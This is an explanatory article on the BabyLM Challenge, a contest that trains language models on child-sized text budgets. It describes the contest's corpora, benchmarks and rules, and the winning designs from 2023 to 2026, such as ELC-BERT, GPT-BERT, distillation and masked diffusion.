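# The BabyLM Challenge and what data-limited language model training has shown

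## The gap between children and language models, and how the challenge tests it

The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly research contest where teams train language models on roughly the amount of language that a child takes in while growing up. A language model is a neural network that learns from text to estimate which words are likely in a given place. The models behind commercial chatbots learn from trillions of words, while BabyLM entrants get at most 100 million, or 10 million in the smaller division. The contest began in 2023 and reached its fourth round in 2026. The organizers provide training text, testing software and sample models, and every team works on the same problem and writes a paper on what it did. Computational linguists call this format a shared task.

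BabyLM lists ten organizers for the 2026 round, including Leshem Choshen of IBM Research and MIT, Aaron Mueller of Boston University, Alex Warstadt of UC San Diego, Tal Linzen of NYU and Ethan Wilcox of Georgetown. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), the report on the first round, gives three aims for the contest: better models of how people acquire language, better training methods, and research on language model training that a university can afford.

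Modelling human acquisition bears on an old dispute in linguistics. Noam Chomsky and others have argued that the speech a child hears fits many possible grammars, so children must be born with constraints that steer them to the right one. If a network with no built-in grammar learned the right rules anyway, that would show that the data can be enough, at least in principle. But Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bigger is not always better* that this argument works only if the network has no advantage that children lack. A model trained on thousands of times more sentences than any child hears may have learned the rules from examples that children never encounter.

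The engineering aim relies on small training runs, which take little compute, so researchers can try many designs before scaling one up. Warstadt and his co-organizers give the example of BERT, a widely used Google model from 2018. Its training hides a share of the words, and researchers left that share poorly tuned for years, although hundreds or even thousands of papers used the procedure.

### How many words a child hears

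The limit of 100 million words is based on recordings of small children. In *Mapping the early language environment using all-day recordings and automated analysis*, Gilkerson, Richards and colleagues (2017) used software to estimate how much English speech surrounded 329 children, aged 2 to 48 months, over whole days. The BabyLM organizers take a figure of 2 to 7 million words a year from this study. Over twelve years that comes to between 24 and 84 million words, which they round up to 100 million. They chose twelve because it is the beginning of adolescence, when a child's grammar is already like an adult's in many respects. They estimate that the smaller budget of 10 million words corresponds to a child's first two to five years.

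These numbers are rough. The oldest children in the recordings were four, so two thirds of the twelve-year span is extrapolation. The count also includes speech that a child only overhears. The amount of speech addressed to the child is smaller and varies by a factor of ten or more across cultures and social groups. The organizers round up from the top of their range, so the budget, if anything, favours the models.

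BabyLM's limit of 100 million words is still tiny by industry standards. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, was trained on 2 trillion tokens, 20,000 times that limit. (A token is a word or a piece of one, so a text contains somewhat more tokens than words, but the difference is too small to matter here.) Llama 3, from 2024, was trained on as many as 15 trillion.

| Model | Training text | Multiple of 100 million words | Orders of magnitude |
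|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2018) | over 3 billion words | 30 | 1.5 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1.4 trillion words | 14,000 | 4.1 |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 2 trillion tokens | 20,000 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 15 trillion tokens | 150,000 | 5.2 |

In their report on the first round, Warstadt and colleagues put the gap at three or four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. That figure fits models somewhat older than Llama 2, for which the gap is slightly larger. For Llama 3, the gap exceeds five orders of magnitude. Uncertainty about how much children hear is small by comparison, because the range from 24 to 84 million words is a factor of 3.5.

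### How a language model learns from text

Nearly all BabyLM entries learn by predicting missing words. The training program shows the network a passage with a word missing, compares its predicted probabilities with the actual word, and adjusts the network's internal numbers (its parameters) to make that word slightly more likely next time. This long first stage, called pretraining, requires only text, without labels or grammar lessons.

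The exercise has two main versions. In causal language modelling, used by the GPT family, the network predicts the next word from only the words to its left. Given "the dog chased the", it should put a high probability on "cat" and a low one on "of". Masked language modelling, used by BERT, hides scattered words and has the network predict them from the text on both sides. In "the dog ___ the cat up a tree", the word "tree" is a clue to the missing verb.

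Either kind of model can score a whole sentence, and much of the testing depends on this. For a causal model the score is the sum of the log probabilities of the words, each given the words before it:

log P(sentence) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A masked model has no natural left-to-right order, so the testing software hides each word in turn, takes the log probability of that word given all the others, and adds up the results. The sum is not a true probability of the sentence, but it can be used to compare two nearly identical sentences. *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) required every entry to supply a score of this kind, but did not require models to be able to write text.

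In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) argue that children learn to produce sentences as well as judge them. A causal model can also produce sentences, but a purely masked one cannot. They add that causal models' predictions track people's reading times and brain activity, which suggests that people also predict upcoming words. A masked model with the highest score may therefore be well engineered but still a doubtful model of how a child learns language.

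An epoch is one pass through the training text. A model trained for ten epochs on a 100-million-word corpus has had a billion word exposures. The first rules set no limit on epochs. The organizers argued that training on small corpora needs repetition to work well, and that people can also return to remembered language and learn from it again. From 2025 on, they capped total exposures.

After pretraining, a model can go through fine-tuning, a second, much shorter round of training on labelled examples of one task. In entailment, a common task, the model receives the premise "Three tall boys are playing soccer" and the hypothesis "Some boys play sports", and must classify the hypothesis as following from the premise, contradicting it, or neither.

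### The tracks and the training text

The Strict track allows 100 million words and the Strict-Small track 10 million. In 2023, teams in both tracks had to train only on text the organizers supplied and could not use models pretrained on other data. A third track, Loose, also had a limit of 100 million words, but teams could choose their own text and add unlimited non-language data, such as images, music or computer code. Model-generated text did not count toward the limit if the model that produced it had also been trained within the limits. During the first round, the organizers also allowed outside tools, such as parsers, in the Loose track if the tool's training text and the rest of the corpus together stayed under 100 million words.

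The Loose track did not return under that name. Later rounds included tracks for images, interaction with a teacher model, and several languages. The Strict and Strict-Small tracks have stayed, and since 2024 teams in them have been able to replace the official corpus with text they choose, within the same word limits.

The official corpus is a compromise between what children hear and the transcripts that exist. The table gives the composition of the Strict track corpus, in millions of words, for the first round and after the 2024 revision.

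| Source | Kind of text | 2023 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | Talk with young children | 4.2 | 29 |
| British National Corpus | Dialogue | 8.2 | 8 |
| Switchboard | Dialogue | 1.2 | 1 |
| OpenSubtitles | Film subtitles | 31.3 | 20 |
| QED | Subtitles of educational videos | 10.2 | none |
| Two collections of children's books | Stories | 8.8 | none |
| Project Gutenberg | Books (only children's stories from 2024) | 9.5 | 26 |
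| Simple English Wikipedia | Simplified articles | 14.7 | 15 |
| Wikipedia | Articles | 10.1 | none |
| Total | | 98.0 | about 100 |

In 2023 about 56% of the words came from transcribed or scripted speech, and about 40% came from sources meant for children or suitable for them, including the educational videos and the simplified encyclopedia. Speech addressed to children made up only 5%. Warstadt and colleagues explain that fewer than 10 million words of such speech were available in transcription, and that children also overhear a good deal of adult talk. The revision dropped the ordinary Wikipedia articles and added much more text from CHILDES, the standard archive of conversations with children. This raised the child-oriented share to 70%, while the share of speech barely changed, at 58%.

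Both percentages slightly overstate how much of the corpus resembles the speech children hear. Bazin and colleagues note that much of CHILDES is the children's own speech, and that film subtitles are often translations of a script, so they may not count as speech. Without OpenSubtitles, the share of speech falls to about 24% for the 2023 corpus and 38% for the revised one. Bazin and colleagues also object that nobody has settled what a "developmentally plausible" corpus should contain, whether in the proportion of speech to books or of child-directed to overheard language. Entrants can also use their own text, which stretches the term further. By Bazin and colleagues' count, the winning 2024 entry trained on a mixture with only about 19% speech.

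Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) report in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that models trained on the official text could produce hate speech. They also report an analysis that found the corpus more toxic than the text used to train larger models such as BERT. For 2026 they released a cleaned version with nearly the same composition.

### What the tests measure

The main test of grammar is BLiMP, which Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, built from 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. One sentence in a pair is grammatical and the other, which differs as little as possible, is not:

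- The cats annoy Tim.
- The cats annoys Tim.

The testing software scores each sentence in a pair as described above, and the model gets the item right if the grammatical sentence scores higher. Guessing would yield 50%. The model is not fine-tuned for the test, so a good result must come from pretraining. The test covers twelve phenomena, of which subject-verb agreement is among the easier. Others concern the placement of question words ("Which bikes is John fixing?" against "Which is John fixing bikes?") or quantifiers ("No boy knew fewer than six guys" against "No boy knew at most six guys"). Scripts generated the sentences from templates, and some are odd, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but the oddity affects both sentences in a pair equally.

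A sentence's probability also depends on its length and on how common its words are. Probability can stand in for grammaticality only because the two sentences in each pair are nearly matched on both. Because their corpora were small, the BabyLM organizers also removed every item in the 2023 tests, including BLiMP, that contained a word appearing fewer than two times in the Strict-Small text.

GLUE here means a selection of language-understanding tasks from two collections, GLUE and SuperGLUE, including entailment, recognizing paraphrases, judging whether a film review is favourable, and answering questions about a passage. The organizers first tried these tasks without fine-tuning, and their baselines did no better than chance. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) revisited this in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* and concluded that the corpora are too small for a model to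 learn how to pick up a task from instructions or a few examples. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanism for this kind of learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The models are therefore fine-tuned on each task separately. A GLUE score reflects both what a model learned from its child-sized corpus and what it learned from the labelled examples, so it is weaker evidence of data efficiency than a BLiMP score.

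MSGS, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set, addresses a different worry, that a model may get answers right for shallow reasons. One of its tasks runs as follows. During fine-tuning the model sees sentences such as "The big dog barked" with the label 1 and "A dog barked" with the label 0. Two rules fit these examples perfectly: label a sentence 1 if it contains an adjective, or label it 1 if it contains the word "the". The test then pulls the two apart:

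| Test sentence | Label under the adjective rule | Label under the "the" rule |
|---|---|---|
| A big dog barked | 1 | 0 |
| The dog barked | 0 | 1 |

The score is a correlation between the model's answers and the grammatical rule. It is 1 if the model consistently follows grammar, −1 if it consistently follows the surface cue, and 0 if it favors neither. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, made twenty such tasks by pairing each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features. Models with little pretraining could detect the grammatical features when there was no competing surface cue, but relied on surface cues when both were available. Only a model pretrained on about 30 billion words chose grammar fairly regularly, so MSGS is a hard test for a model trained on 100 million words. Nobody has given the test to people, so there is no human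 score to compare with the models' scores.

EWoK tests common sense rather than grammar. In an example from *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024), the context is "The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left", and the correct closing sentence puts the piano to the right of Ali, not to the left. A twin item has Ali turn right, which reverses the answer. A model that favours the same closing sentence regardless of context will get one twin right and the other wrong, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing. The items cover eleven domains, from social relations to the behaviour of materials. Some of these are hard to learn from text, because people seldom write down what everyone can see.

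In 2023, BLiMP and its supplement made up 50% of the overall score, GLUE 30% and MSGS 20%. The organizers admit that they had no strong reason for these weights, but the winners stayed the same under a wide range of other weights. The 2025 challenge kept BLiMP, GLUE and EWoK from the year before.

Each year, about two weeks before the deadline, the organizers release hidden tasks so that teams gain less from tuning their models to the published tests. MSGS and the BLiMP supplement were hidden tasks in 2023. The supplement checks, among other things, whether a model favors an answer beginning with "you" after a question beginning with "Can I". EWoK was a hidden task in 2024. The hidden tasks of 2025 included one that asks for the past tense of invented verbs, such as "veed", and compares the model's choices with those people make.

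## The 2023 and 2024 rounds, with no limit on repeated training

The rules of the first two rounds limited how much text a model could train on, but not how many times it could train on that text. Lucas Georges Gabriel Charpentier and David Samuel of the University of Oslo won the Strict and Strict-Small tracks in 2023 with ELC-BERT, and won both again in 2024 with GPT-BERT. Both models build on LTG-BERT, a design for small corpora that Samuel and other Oslo researchers published in early 2023.

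### ELC-BERT, the 2023 winner

LTG-BERT is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. LTG-BERT has twelve layers, each with two parts. The attention part updates each token's vector with information from the other tokens, drawing more from some than from others. The feed-forward part then transforms each vector separately.

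In *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape*, Samuel, Kutuzov and colleagues (2023) combined four changes to this design, all previously proposed by other researchers. The first is extra layer normalization, which rescales the vectors to keep their values in a steady range. BERT's original arrangement tended to break down late in training, and the extra step prevents this. The second, GEGLU, changes the feed-forward part to compute two transformations of the same vector and multiply them number by number, so that one controls how much of the other gets through.

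The third change is disentangled attention. BERT mixes a token's identity and position into one vector at the start, while LTG-BERT keeps them separate. The attention score from one token to another is then the sum of three terms: how well the two tokens match, how the first token relates to the second one's relative position, and how the second token relates to the first one's relative position. The fourth change is scaled initialization. The random starting values in the feed-forward parts of the network get smaller from layer to layer, which also steadies training.

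To measure the effect of each change, Samuel and colleagues undid them one at a time and retrained the model on the British National Corpus, 100 million words of mostly written British English. The table gives the effects in percentage points on an entailment task and on BLiMP.

| What they undid | Entailment | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| Extra layer normalization | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| GEGLU | −0.3 | −0.1 |
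| Disentangled attention | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Scaled initialization | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Stronger weight decay | −1.4 | −0.7 |

None of the four changes raises the BLiMP score by more than 0.1 points, and disentangled attention lowers it by 0.6. Weight decay, in the last row, matters more, though it isn't part of the architecture. It pulls every parameter slightly toward zero during training, and the usual setting for BERT was ten times weaker than the one that worked here. Samuel and colleagues suspect that small corpora got a bad reputation partly because researchers had not tuned such settings.

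ELC-BERT, short for "Every Layer Counts", adds one idea. In an ordinary transformer, the input to each layer is the plain sum of what all earlier layers put out, so every earlier layer counts equally. Charpentier and Samuel (2023), in *Not all layers are equally as important*, replaced the sum with a weighted average:

input(n) = a(0,n) · output(0) + a(1,n) · output(1) + … + a(n−1,n) · output(n−1)

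Output(0) is the word vectors that enter the network. The weights for each layer add up to 1, and the model learns them along with its other parameters. At the start of training, the layer just before has the largest weight. In one trained version, the first five layers drew heavily on the original word vectors, while each of layers six to ten drew mostly on the three layers before it and on layers four and five.

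ELC-BERT scored 0.74 overall in the Strict track, compared with 0.60 for the best baseline, a small causal model. In Strict-Small the scores were 0.66 and 0.50. But Charpentier and Samuel also trained plain LTG-BERT on the same Strict corpus, and the weighted layers made little difference. ELC-BERT scored 85.3 on BLiMP against 85.8 for plain LTG-BERT, and 78.3 on GLUE against 77.9, a gap that they say could be due to chance. The only clear gain was on MSGS, where the score rose from −0.42 to −0.26, though a negative score still indicates a preference for surface cues.

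The Strict runner-up, BootBERT, also used LTG-BERT and scored 0.70. Later work by Wilcox and colleagues found that plain LTG-BERT did about as well as ELC-BERT, so the second round used the simpler model as a baseline (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*).

### How much text the winner processed

Warstadt and colleagues report that ELC-BERT trained for more than 450 epochs in the Strict track. With a corpus of 98 million words, that is about 44 billion word exposures. A person who heard 7 million words a year, the top of the range in the recordings behind the contest's word limit, would take about 6,300 years to hear that many. For Strict-Small, they report over 2,000 epochs on 10 million words, or about 20 billion exposures.

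ELC-BERT processed about half as many tokens in training as BERT did, on a corpus about 3% the size. Charpentier and Samuel list 15,625 training steps, each with 32,768 passages of 128 tokens, for a total of about 66 billion tokens. The total in words is lower, because many words split into more than one token. BERT processed about 128 billion tokens.

The baselines trained for only 20 epochs, or about 2 billion exposures. The gap between 0.74 and 0.60 therefore reflects both a better design and 22 times as much training, and the contest provides no way to separate the two effects.

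Samuel and colleagues tested shorter training for LTG-BERT on their own corpus. Halving the usual number of steps caused no measurable loss in performance. Cutting it to a quarter lowered the average on four GLUE tasks from 88.2 to 87.5 and BLiMP from 83.4 to 83.2. Some of the repetition is evidently wasted, but even the shortest run went through each token about 250 times, so these results don't show how LTG-BERT would perform with the baselines' 20 epochs. Warstadt and colleagues had reservations about their challenge's winner, writing that training for hundreds of epochs is not cognitively plausible and does not help researchers who have only a university's budget.

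### Recombined text, short passages and distillation

Other teams got more out of the corpus by changing how they presented it. The Contextualizer, which won the Loose track with 0.73, cut the text into chunks and joined chunks from different contexts into new training passages. Repeating this 40 times produced as many passages from 100 million words as a corpus of 4 billion words would. According to Warstadt and colleagues, this worked better than 40 epochs on the same fixed passages. Both methods use the same amount of training, so the gain must come from the recombination, probably because each chunk follows different text every time, which gives the model less chance to memorize the sequence.

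Several teams trained on short passages or single sentences instead of long stretches of a document, and this helped fairly consistently. One of them, McGill-BERT, placed among the top three in all three tracks. The contest's evaluation may favour short inputs because one of its tests, BLiMP, consists of isolated sentences.

BabyLlama took a different route, called distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the predictions of "teacher" models as well as from the text. Timiryasov and Tastet (2023), in *Baby Llama*, first trained two teachers on the 10 million words of the Strict-Small corpus, one with 705 million parameters and one with 360 million. Then they trained a student with 58 million parameters on the same text, using this measure of error (training makes it as small as possible):

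L = ½ · L(text) + ½ · L(teachers)

L(text) is the usual penalty for giving the actual next word a low probability. L(teachers) measures how far the student's probabilities for all possible next words are from those of the teachers. If the text reads "the dog chased the cat", ordinary training rewards only "cat" as the word after "the dog chased the". The student also learns from the teachers' probabilities, which may give some chance to "ball" and "squirrel" and almost none to "of". Timiryasov and Tastet flattened both the student's and the teachers' probabilities a little so that less likely words would count more.

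On most of the grammar tests, the student did better than either teacher, the two teachers' averaged predictions, and a model of its own size trained without teachers. Timiryasov and Tastet also tried four and six teachers, but two worked best.

BabyLlama also repeated its text very little. The two teachers trained for six and four epochs and the student for six, for a total of about 160 million word exposures, fewer than the 200 million of a Strict-Small baseline. BabyLlama scored 0.60, compared with 0.50 for the best baseline, while ELC-BERT reached 0.66 with more than a hundred times as many exposures as BabyLlama. Exposures are not the same as compute, since the larger teacher has twelve times as many parameters as the student. Timiryasov and Tastet caution that their models had more parameters than the corpus had tokens, whereas large commercial models have fewer parameters than training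 tokens, so the method may not work as well for those models.

The same two researchers returned with *BabyLlama-2* (2024), whose distilled models again outperformed their teachers. It came third in Strict-Small that year.

### Curriculum learning

Curriculum learning was the most popular idea of the first round, and 13 of the 31 teams tried it. Some ranked sentences by length, word frequency, grammatical complexity or the probability a model assigned them. Others sorted whole sources by difficulty or expanded the vocabulary during training. Most saw no consistent improvement across the tests. Warstadt and colleagues count the Contextualizer among the 13 because it trained on one source at a time. But it shuffled the order of the sources in every epoch, so an easy-to-hard progression can hardly explain its score.

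A team could fail with a curriculum simply by choosing a bad one. Diehl Martinez, Goriely and McGovern (2023), in *CLIMB*, dealt with this by testing many versions on one small masked model with eight layers. They kept the architecture and settings fixed and compared every version with the same model trained without a curriculum. They tried three kinds:

- Vocabulary. At first the model sees only 10% of the vocabulary, and a placeholder stands in for every other token. The rest arrives gradually, either the most frequent tokens first, or nouns and verbs first, or in an order that mixes the two.
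- Data. The model starts with speech to children and works up through dialogue, subtitles and stories to Wikipedia. In other versions a simple word-frequency model ranks the passages, or the model in training does so itself and updates the ranking every 25,000 steps.
- Objective. The model first predicts only the class of a hidden word, such as noun or verb, and later the exact word. In some versions it does both from the start.

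The difficulty increased either at a steady rate or quickly at first and then more slowly.

None of these curricula brought consistent gains. When a model's own estimates set the difficulty of the text, only one of 24 results beat the model trained without a curriculum. Sorting text by source did better, and with the fast-then-slow schedule it beat that model on BLiMP and MSGS, but not on GLUE or the BLiMP supplement. Combining all three kinds of curriculum gave a better BLiMP score than any single one but didn't help on the other tests. With so many comparisons, a few curricula would come out ahead by chance. In the experiments on objectives, predicting word classes and exact words together from the start generally beat doing one after the other, which supports adding a second task rather than ordering tasks by difficulty.

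Diehl Martinez and colleagues had tuned the size and vocabulary of their eight-layer model, so even without a curriculum it scored 75.4 on BLiMP, compared with 69.5 for the best of the organizers' baselines on that test. A team that compared its curriculum only with the official baselines could easily have mistaken the benefit of tuning for a benefit of the curriculum. The organizers gave *CLIMB* an award for its negative result.

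Curriculum learning was again the most popular approach in 2024, and its average scores were still low. The more encouraging attempts varied what the model had to predict instead of the order of the text. In *Using Curriculum Masking Based on Child Language Development* (2024), the training program hid simple nouns first and gradually added other parts of speech. The model learned faster than with ordinary masking, so it might need fewer epochs. Mueller and colleagues single out another entry in which the hidden parts of speech changed over time, and they advise future teams to consider changes other than data order.

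### GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner

GPT-BERT trains one network on both causal and masked language modelling. Combining them is difficult because they make predictions at different positions. In "the dog chased the cat", a causal model predicts "cat" at the position of the preceding word, the second "the", while a masked model predicts it at the position of the hidden word itself.

In *GPT or BERT* (2024), Charpentier and Samuel removed this difference by moving the masked predictions one place earlier. When the training program hides "cat", the network predicts it from the position of "the", as a causal model does. Every position is then used to predict the word that follows it. Causal and masked training now differ only in which words the network can see, so the same parameters work for both, and the finished model can run as either type.

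Each GPT-BERT training batch mixes masked and causal examples, with far more masked ones. *GPT or BERT* gives a ratio of one causal to fifteen masked for the final model, while Mueller and colleagues give one to seven. The model also kept ELC-BERT's weighted layers, added gates to attention, and used its own mixture of training text.

The overall score in 2024 was the average of the percentage scores on BLiMP, its supplement, GLUE and EWoK, so it cannot be compared with the 2023 score.

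| Track | GPT-BERT | Second place | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 75.7 | 67.8 | 64.8 (LTG-BERT) |
| Strict-Small | 70.4 | 66.5 | 61.6 (BabyLlama) |

GPT-BERT's eleven-point lead over LTG-BERT may overstate the benefit of combining the objectives, because the baseline was weak. When the organizers trained LTG-BERT, training was unstable and the resulting model scored only 69.2 on BLiMP. Charpentier and Samuel had scored 85.8 with the same design a year earlier, though on a slightly different corpus and selection of test items. GPT-BERT scored 86.1. *GPT or BERT* concedes that the baselines' smaller training budget may explain most of the gap.

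Better evidence for mixing objectives comes from comparisons with equal amounts of training. *AntLM* (Yu, 2024) switched between causal and masked epochs in the Strict-Small track. With the same number of epochs, this improved BabyLlama's average score by 1% and LTG-BERT's by 2.2%. The best schedule for LTG-BERT was 6 causal epochs, then 60 masked, then 6 causal. Charpentier and Samuel also found that their mixed training beat purely causal or purely masked training. The benefit appears to be real but only a few points.

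### Which approaches went with high scores in 2024

Mueller and colleagues looked for patterns across the 64 models of the second round, eight of which were trained on images as well as text. They used regression to estimate how much each factor adds to the average score on the text tests when the others stay the same. The teams labelled their own approaches.

| Approach | Points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
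| Dataset creation | +4.8 | below 0.05 |
| New training objective | +4.5 | below 0.001 |
| New architecture | +3.5 | below 0.05 |
| Curriculum learning | −3.6 | 0.055 |
| Linguistic bias | −7.3 | below 0.001 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the approach made no difference, and by convention researchers look for a value below 0.05. The p-value for curriculum learning is just above that threshold. "Linguistic bias" covers attempts to build knowledge of human language into the model, such as an architecture that encourages it to analyse sentences as trees.

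These numbers describe the entries and do not measure what a method would do for a given model. Teams chose their own methods, and a team that was good at tuning may also have preferred new objectives. Teams that built in linguistic structure may have cared more about a linguistic question than about their ranking. The regression left out interactions because the model would not fit with them, so it cannot show whether a new objective helps only with a certain architecture. GPT-BERT combined a new objective, a modified architecture and its own training text, and its high score raises the estimate for every approach its team listed.

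As described, this regression did not account for compute either. In a separate regression that accounted for compute, track, and the basic design of the network, scores rose by 2.7 points for each unit of the logarithm of training FLOPs (p below 0.01). One unit is 2.7 times as much compute if the logarithm is natural, the default in the statistics software used, or ten times as much if it is base 10. No basic design had a statistically significant effect. LTG-BERT produced the highest individual scores but also the widest spread, which fits the organizers' trouble in training it. The result for compute has the same weakness as the others, since teams that had the resources for long training runs could also try more settings before choosing one.

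## The 2025 and 2026 rounds, with repetition capped

In 2025 the organizers began to limit how many times a model could go over its training text. A Strict-Small model may train on at most 100 million words, counting repeats, and a model in any other track on at most 1 billion. This allows 10 epochs on a corpus of the maximum size. ELC-BERT trained on about 44 billion words, counting repeats, in the 2023 Strict track, so the new rule would have stopped it about 2% of the way through training.

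Charpentier and colleagues give two reasons for the cap. First, children may replay what they remember, but they do not hear the same sentence dozens or hundreds of times. Second, the 2024 round had shown that more epochs raised scores, which favoured groups with more hardware. Those groups can still try more settings before their final run, but groups with less hardware can now repeat that run. The cap still allows up to a billion words of training, which a person hearing 7 million words a year would need about 140 years to hear.

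The rules do not limit compute directly, so a team may use a larger network or do more calculation per word. Choshen and colleagues explain that operations are harder to count than words. They add that, by some estimates, BabyLM models are unlikely to use more computation than a child has available.

Teams must also submit checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. They save one every million words up to 10 million, then every 10 million up to 100 million, then every 100 million up to a billion. A fully trained Strict model has 28 checkpoints, which the organizers can use to compare how the model learns with how children learn.

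### Measures of human-likeness

The 2025 round gave separate awards for accuracy on language tasks, which the organizers call the NLP (natural language processing) score, and for resemblance to people, which they measured in three ways.

The first measure uses reading times. People tend to slow down at words they did not expect, and a language model's counterpart to this is surprisal:

surprisal(word) = −log P(word | context)

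With natural logarithms, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 0.7, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of 6.9. The test correlates these values with how long people took to read each word or how long they looked at it.

The second measure uses invented words. The past tense of "veed" could be "veeded", "ved" or "vode", and the noun from "cormasive" could be "cormasiveness" or "cormasivity". A model cannot have memorized the answer, so it must generalize from words it knows. The score is the correlation between the model's probabilities for the forms and people's preferences among them.

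For the third measure, age of acquisition, the testing software uses the checkpoints to follow a word's surprisal through training. It fits an S-shaped curve to the surprisal and estimates when the model learned the word. It then correlates these estimates with the ages at which children learn the same words, taken from the Wordbank database.

The published score is the average correlation times 100, so a score of 20 means an average correlation of 0.2. Reading times have little influence on the score. In Charpentier and colleagues' training curves, reading-time scores stay below 0.1 for every model, while scores on invented adjectives range from about −0.5 to above 0.5.

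The NLP score also gained two tests. In entity tracking, a text describes objects going in and out of numbered boxes, and the model must pick the right contents of one box from five options. COMPS tests whether a model applies the properties of a category to an invented kind of thing within it.

### How the 2025 winners work

A masked diffusion model by Despoina Kosmopoulou and colleagues won the NLP award in the Strict track. Ordinary masked language modelling hides a fairly steady share of the words, while masked diffusion varies the share from almost none to almost all, so the model learns both to fill a single gap and to rebuild a passage from a few remaining words. It can also generate text by starting with every word hidden and filling the words in over several steps. The winning model's masking schedule took word frequency into account.

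Lukas Edman and Alexander Fraser won the NLP award in Strict-Small with AMLM (adaptive masked language modelling). Their training program tracks which tokens the model predicts poorly and hides those more often. If a model nearly always restores a hidden "of", it learns little from restoring it again.

Joonas Tapaninaho's MoEP won the human-likeness award in Strict-Small. It is a mixture of experts, a network in which a learned switch sends each token through only some of the alternative blocks of layers, so the blocks can specialize. MoEP learned faster than an ordinary GPT-2 network early in training but was less stable later. It did particularly well on age of acquisition.

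CLASS-IT, by Luca Capone and colleagues, won the human-likeness award in the Strict track. They fine-tuned a small model on a general set of instructions paired with suitable responses, a common step in making commercial chatbots.

BLM, by Jonas Mayer Martins and colleagues, won both awards in the Interaction track, which was new in 2025 and let entrants train with the help of a larger "teacher" model. BLM writes a continuation of a story's opening, and the teacher, a Llama model from Meta, scores it for readability, coherence and creativity but doesn't provide a better version. Reinforcement learning then adjusts BLM's parameters to make continuations like the high-scoring ones more likely.

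### The winners against the baselines

Charpentier and colleagues name diffusion, mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning with a teacher as especially effective. Their scores support this only in part.

| Track | Award | Winner | Score | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | NLP | Diffusion model | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| Strict | Human-likeness | CLASS-IT | 20.4 | 26.5 |
| Strict-Small | NLP | AMLM | 58.3 | 57.3 |
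| Strict-Small | Human-likeness | MoEP | 31.5 | 19.8 |
| Interaction | NLP | BLM | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| Interaction | Human-likeness | BLM | 20.8 | 20.4 |

In the Strict track, both winners scored below GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, which the organizers had retrained within the new limit as a baseline. The organizers trained three versions with different mixtures of causal and masked prediction, and evaluated each version with both methods. The diffusion model scored below five of the six results.

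The wins by AMLM and BLM could easily be due to chance. Each leads by a point or less, and Charpentier and colleagues give one score per model with no margin of error. Some of the tests are also noisy, which is partly why *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats EWoK, entity tracking and the BLiMP supplement as secondary evidence.

MoEP's lead of almost 12 points is much larger. Its human-likeness score is the highest in any track, although Strict models trained on ten times as much text. But this measure is unstable. Two versions of AMLM differ by only 0.3 points on the NLP score, yet one scores 8.4 on human-likeness and the other 26.7. One of the Strict-Small GPT-BERT models scores 9.5 when it fills in hidden words and 18.9 when it predicts from left to right.

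Charpentier and colleagues also conclude that the successful methods produce better models of human language processing. The NLP winners in the Strict and Strict-Small tracks are evidence against this, since their human-likeness scores (12.6 and 8.4) are lower than every baseline's in their tracks.

The first two rounds left open whether designs in the LTG-BERT family won only because they trained for so long. Among the baselines, GPT-BERT scored up to 63.0 in the Strict track and GPT-2 scored 55.4, although both trained for 10 epochs and were nearly the same size. GPT-BERT's advantage therefore does not depend on hundreds of epochs. Some of it may come from tuning, because the organizers trained GPT-2 as a deliberately naive baseline and took GPT-BERT's more elaborate training schedule from a winning entry.

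### Curricula, compute and the course of training

As before, curriculum learning was the most popular approach, but no winner relied on it. Papers at the workshop suggest that which text a model trains on matters more than ordering it from easy to hard. In some of them, the model being trained selected its own text, for instance the passages it was most uncertain about. Charpentier and colleagues judge this more effective than orderings designed by people, and attribute the gains to grouping similar examples together. But the best Strict-Small entry that added such selection to GPT-BERT had an NLP score of 50.3, below the plain GPT-BERT baselines, which scored between 54.0 and 57.3.

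Matthew Theodore Roque and Dan John Velasco found a narrower use for curricula. They used a language model to simplify part of the training text. Models with fewer than 200 million parameters benefited from being trained on the simple version before the complex one, while larger models did better when the two alternated.

Small practical choices often mattered as much as a new architecture. Necva Bölücü and Burcu Can split words into meaningful parts, such as stems and endings, instead of using the standard frequency-based method. Charpentier and colleagues report that this change improved results by about 20% on EWoK and 40% on entity tracking. Other teams got better results from smaller training batches or from passage lengths that suited the network.

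In 2024, scores rose with training FLOPs. In 2025, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between the two in the Strict or Strict-Small track, and a positive one only in the Interaction track. This would be expected if much of the advantage of extra compute in 2024 came from repetition, because under the cap a team can use more compute only by increasing the computation per word. But the Strict track received only seven models, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

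The checkpoints show that abilities develop in different ways. BLiMP scores rose with the amount of training in all models. Scores on the past tense of invented verbs stayed flat for the first 10 to 50 million words, then rose. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that the models may at first memorize verbs or overextend a pattern and only later find the general rule, though they have not tested this. Entity tracking scores started high, fell and recovered, most clearly in the Strict track. Reading-time scores and scores on invented adjectives showed no strong relationship with the amount of training.

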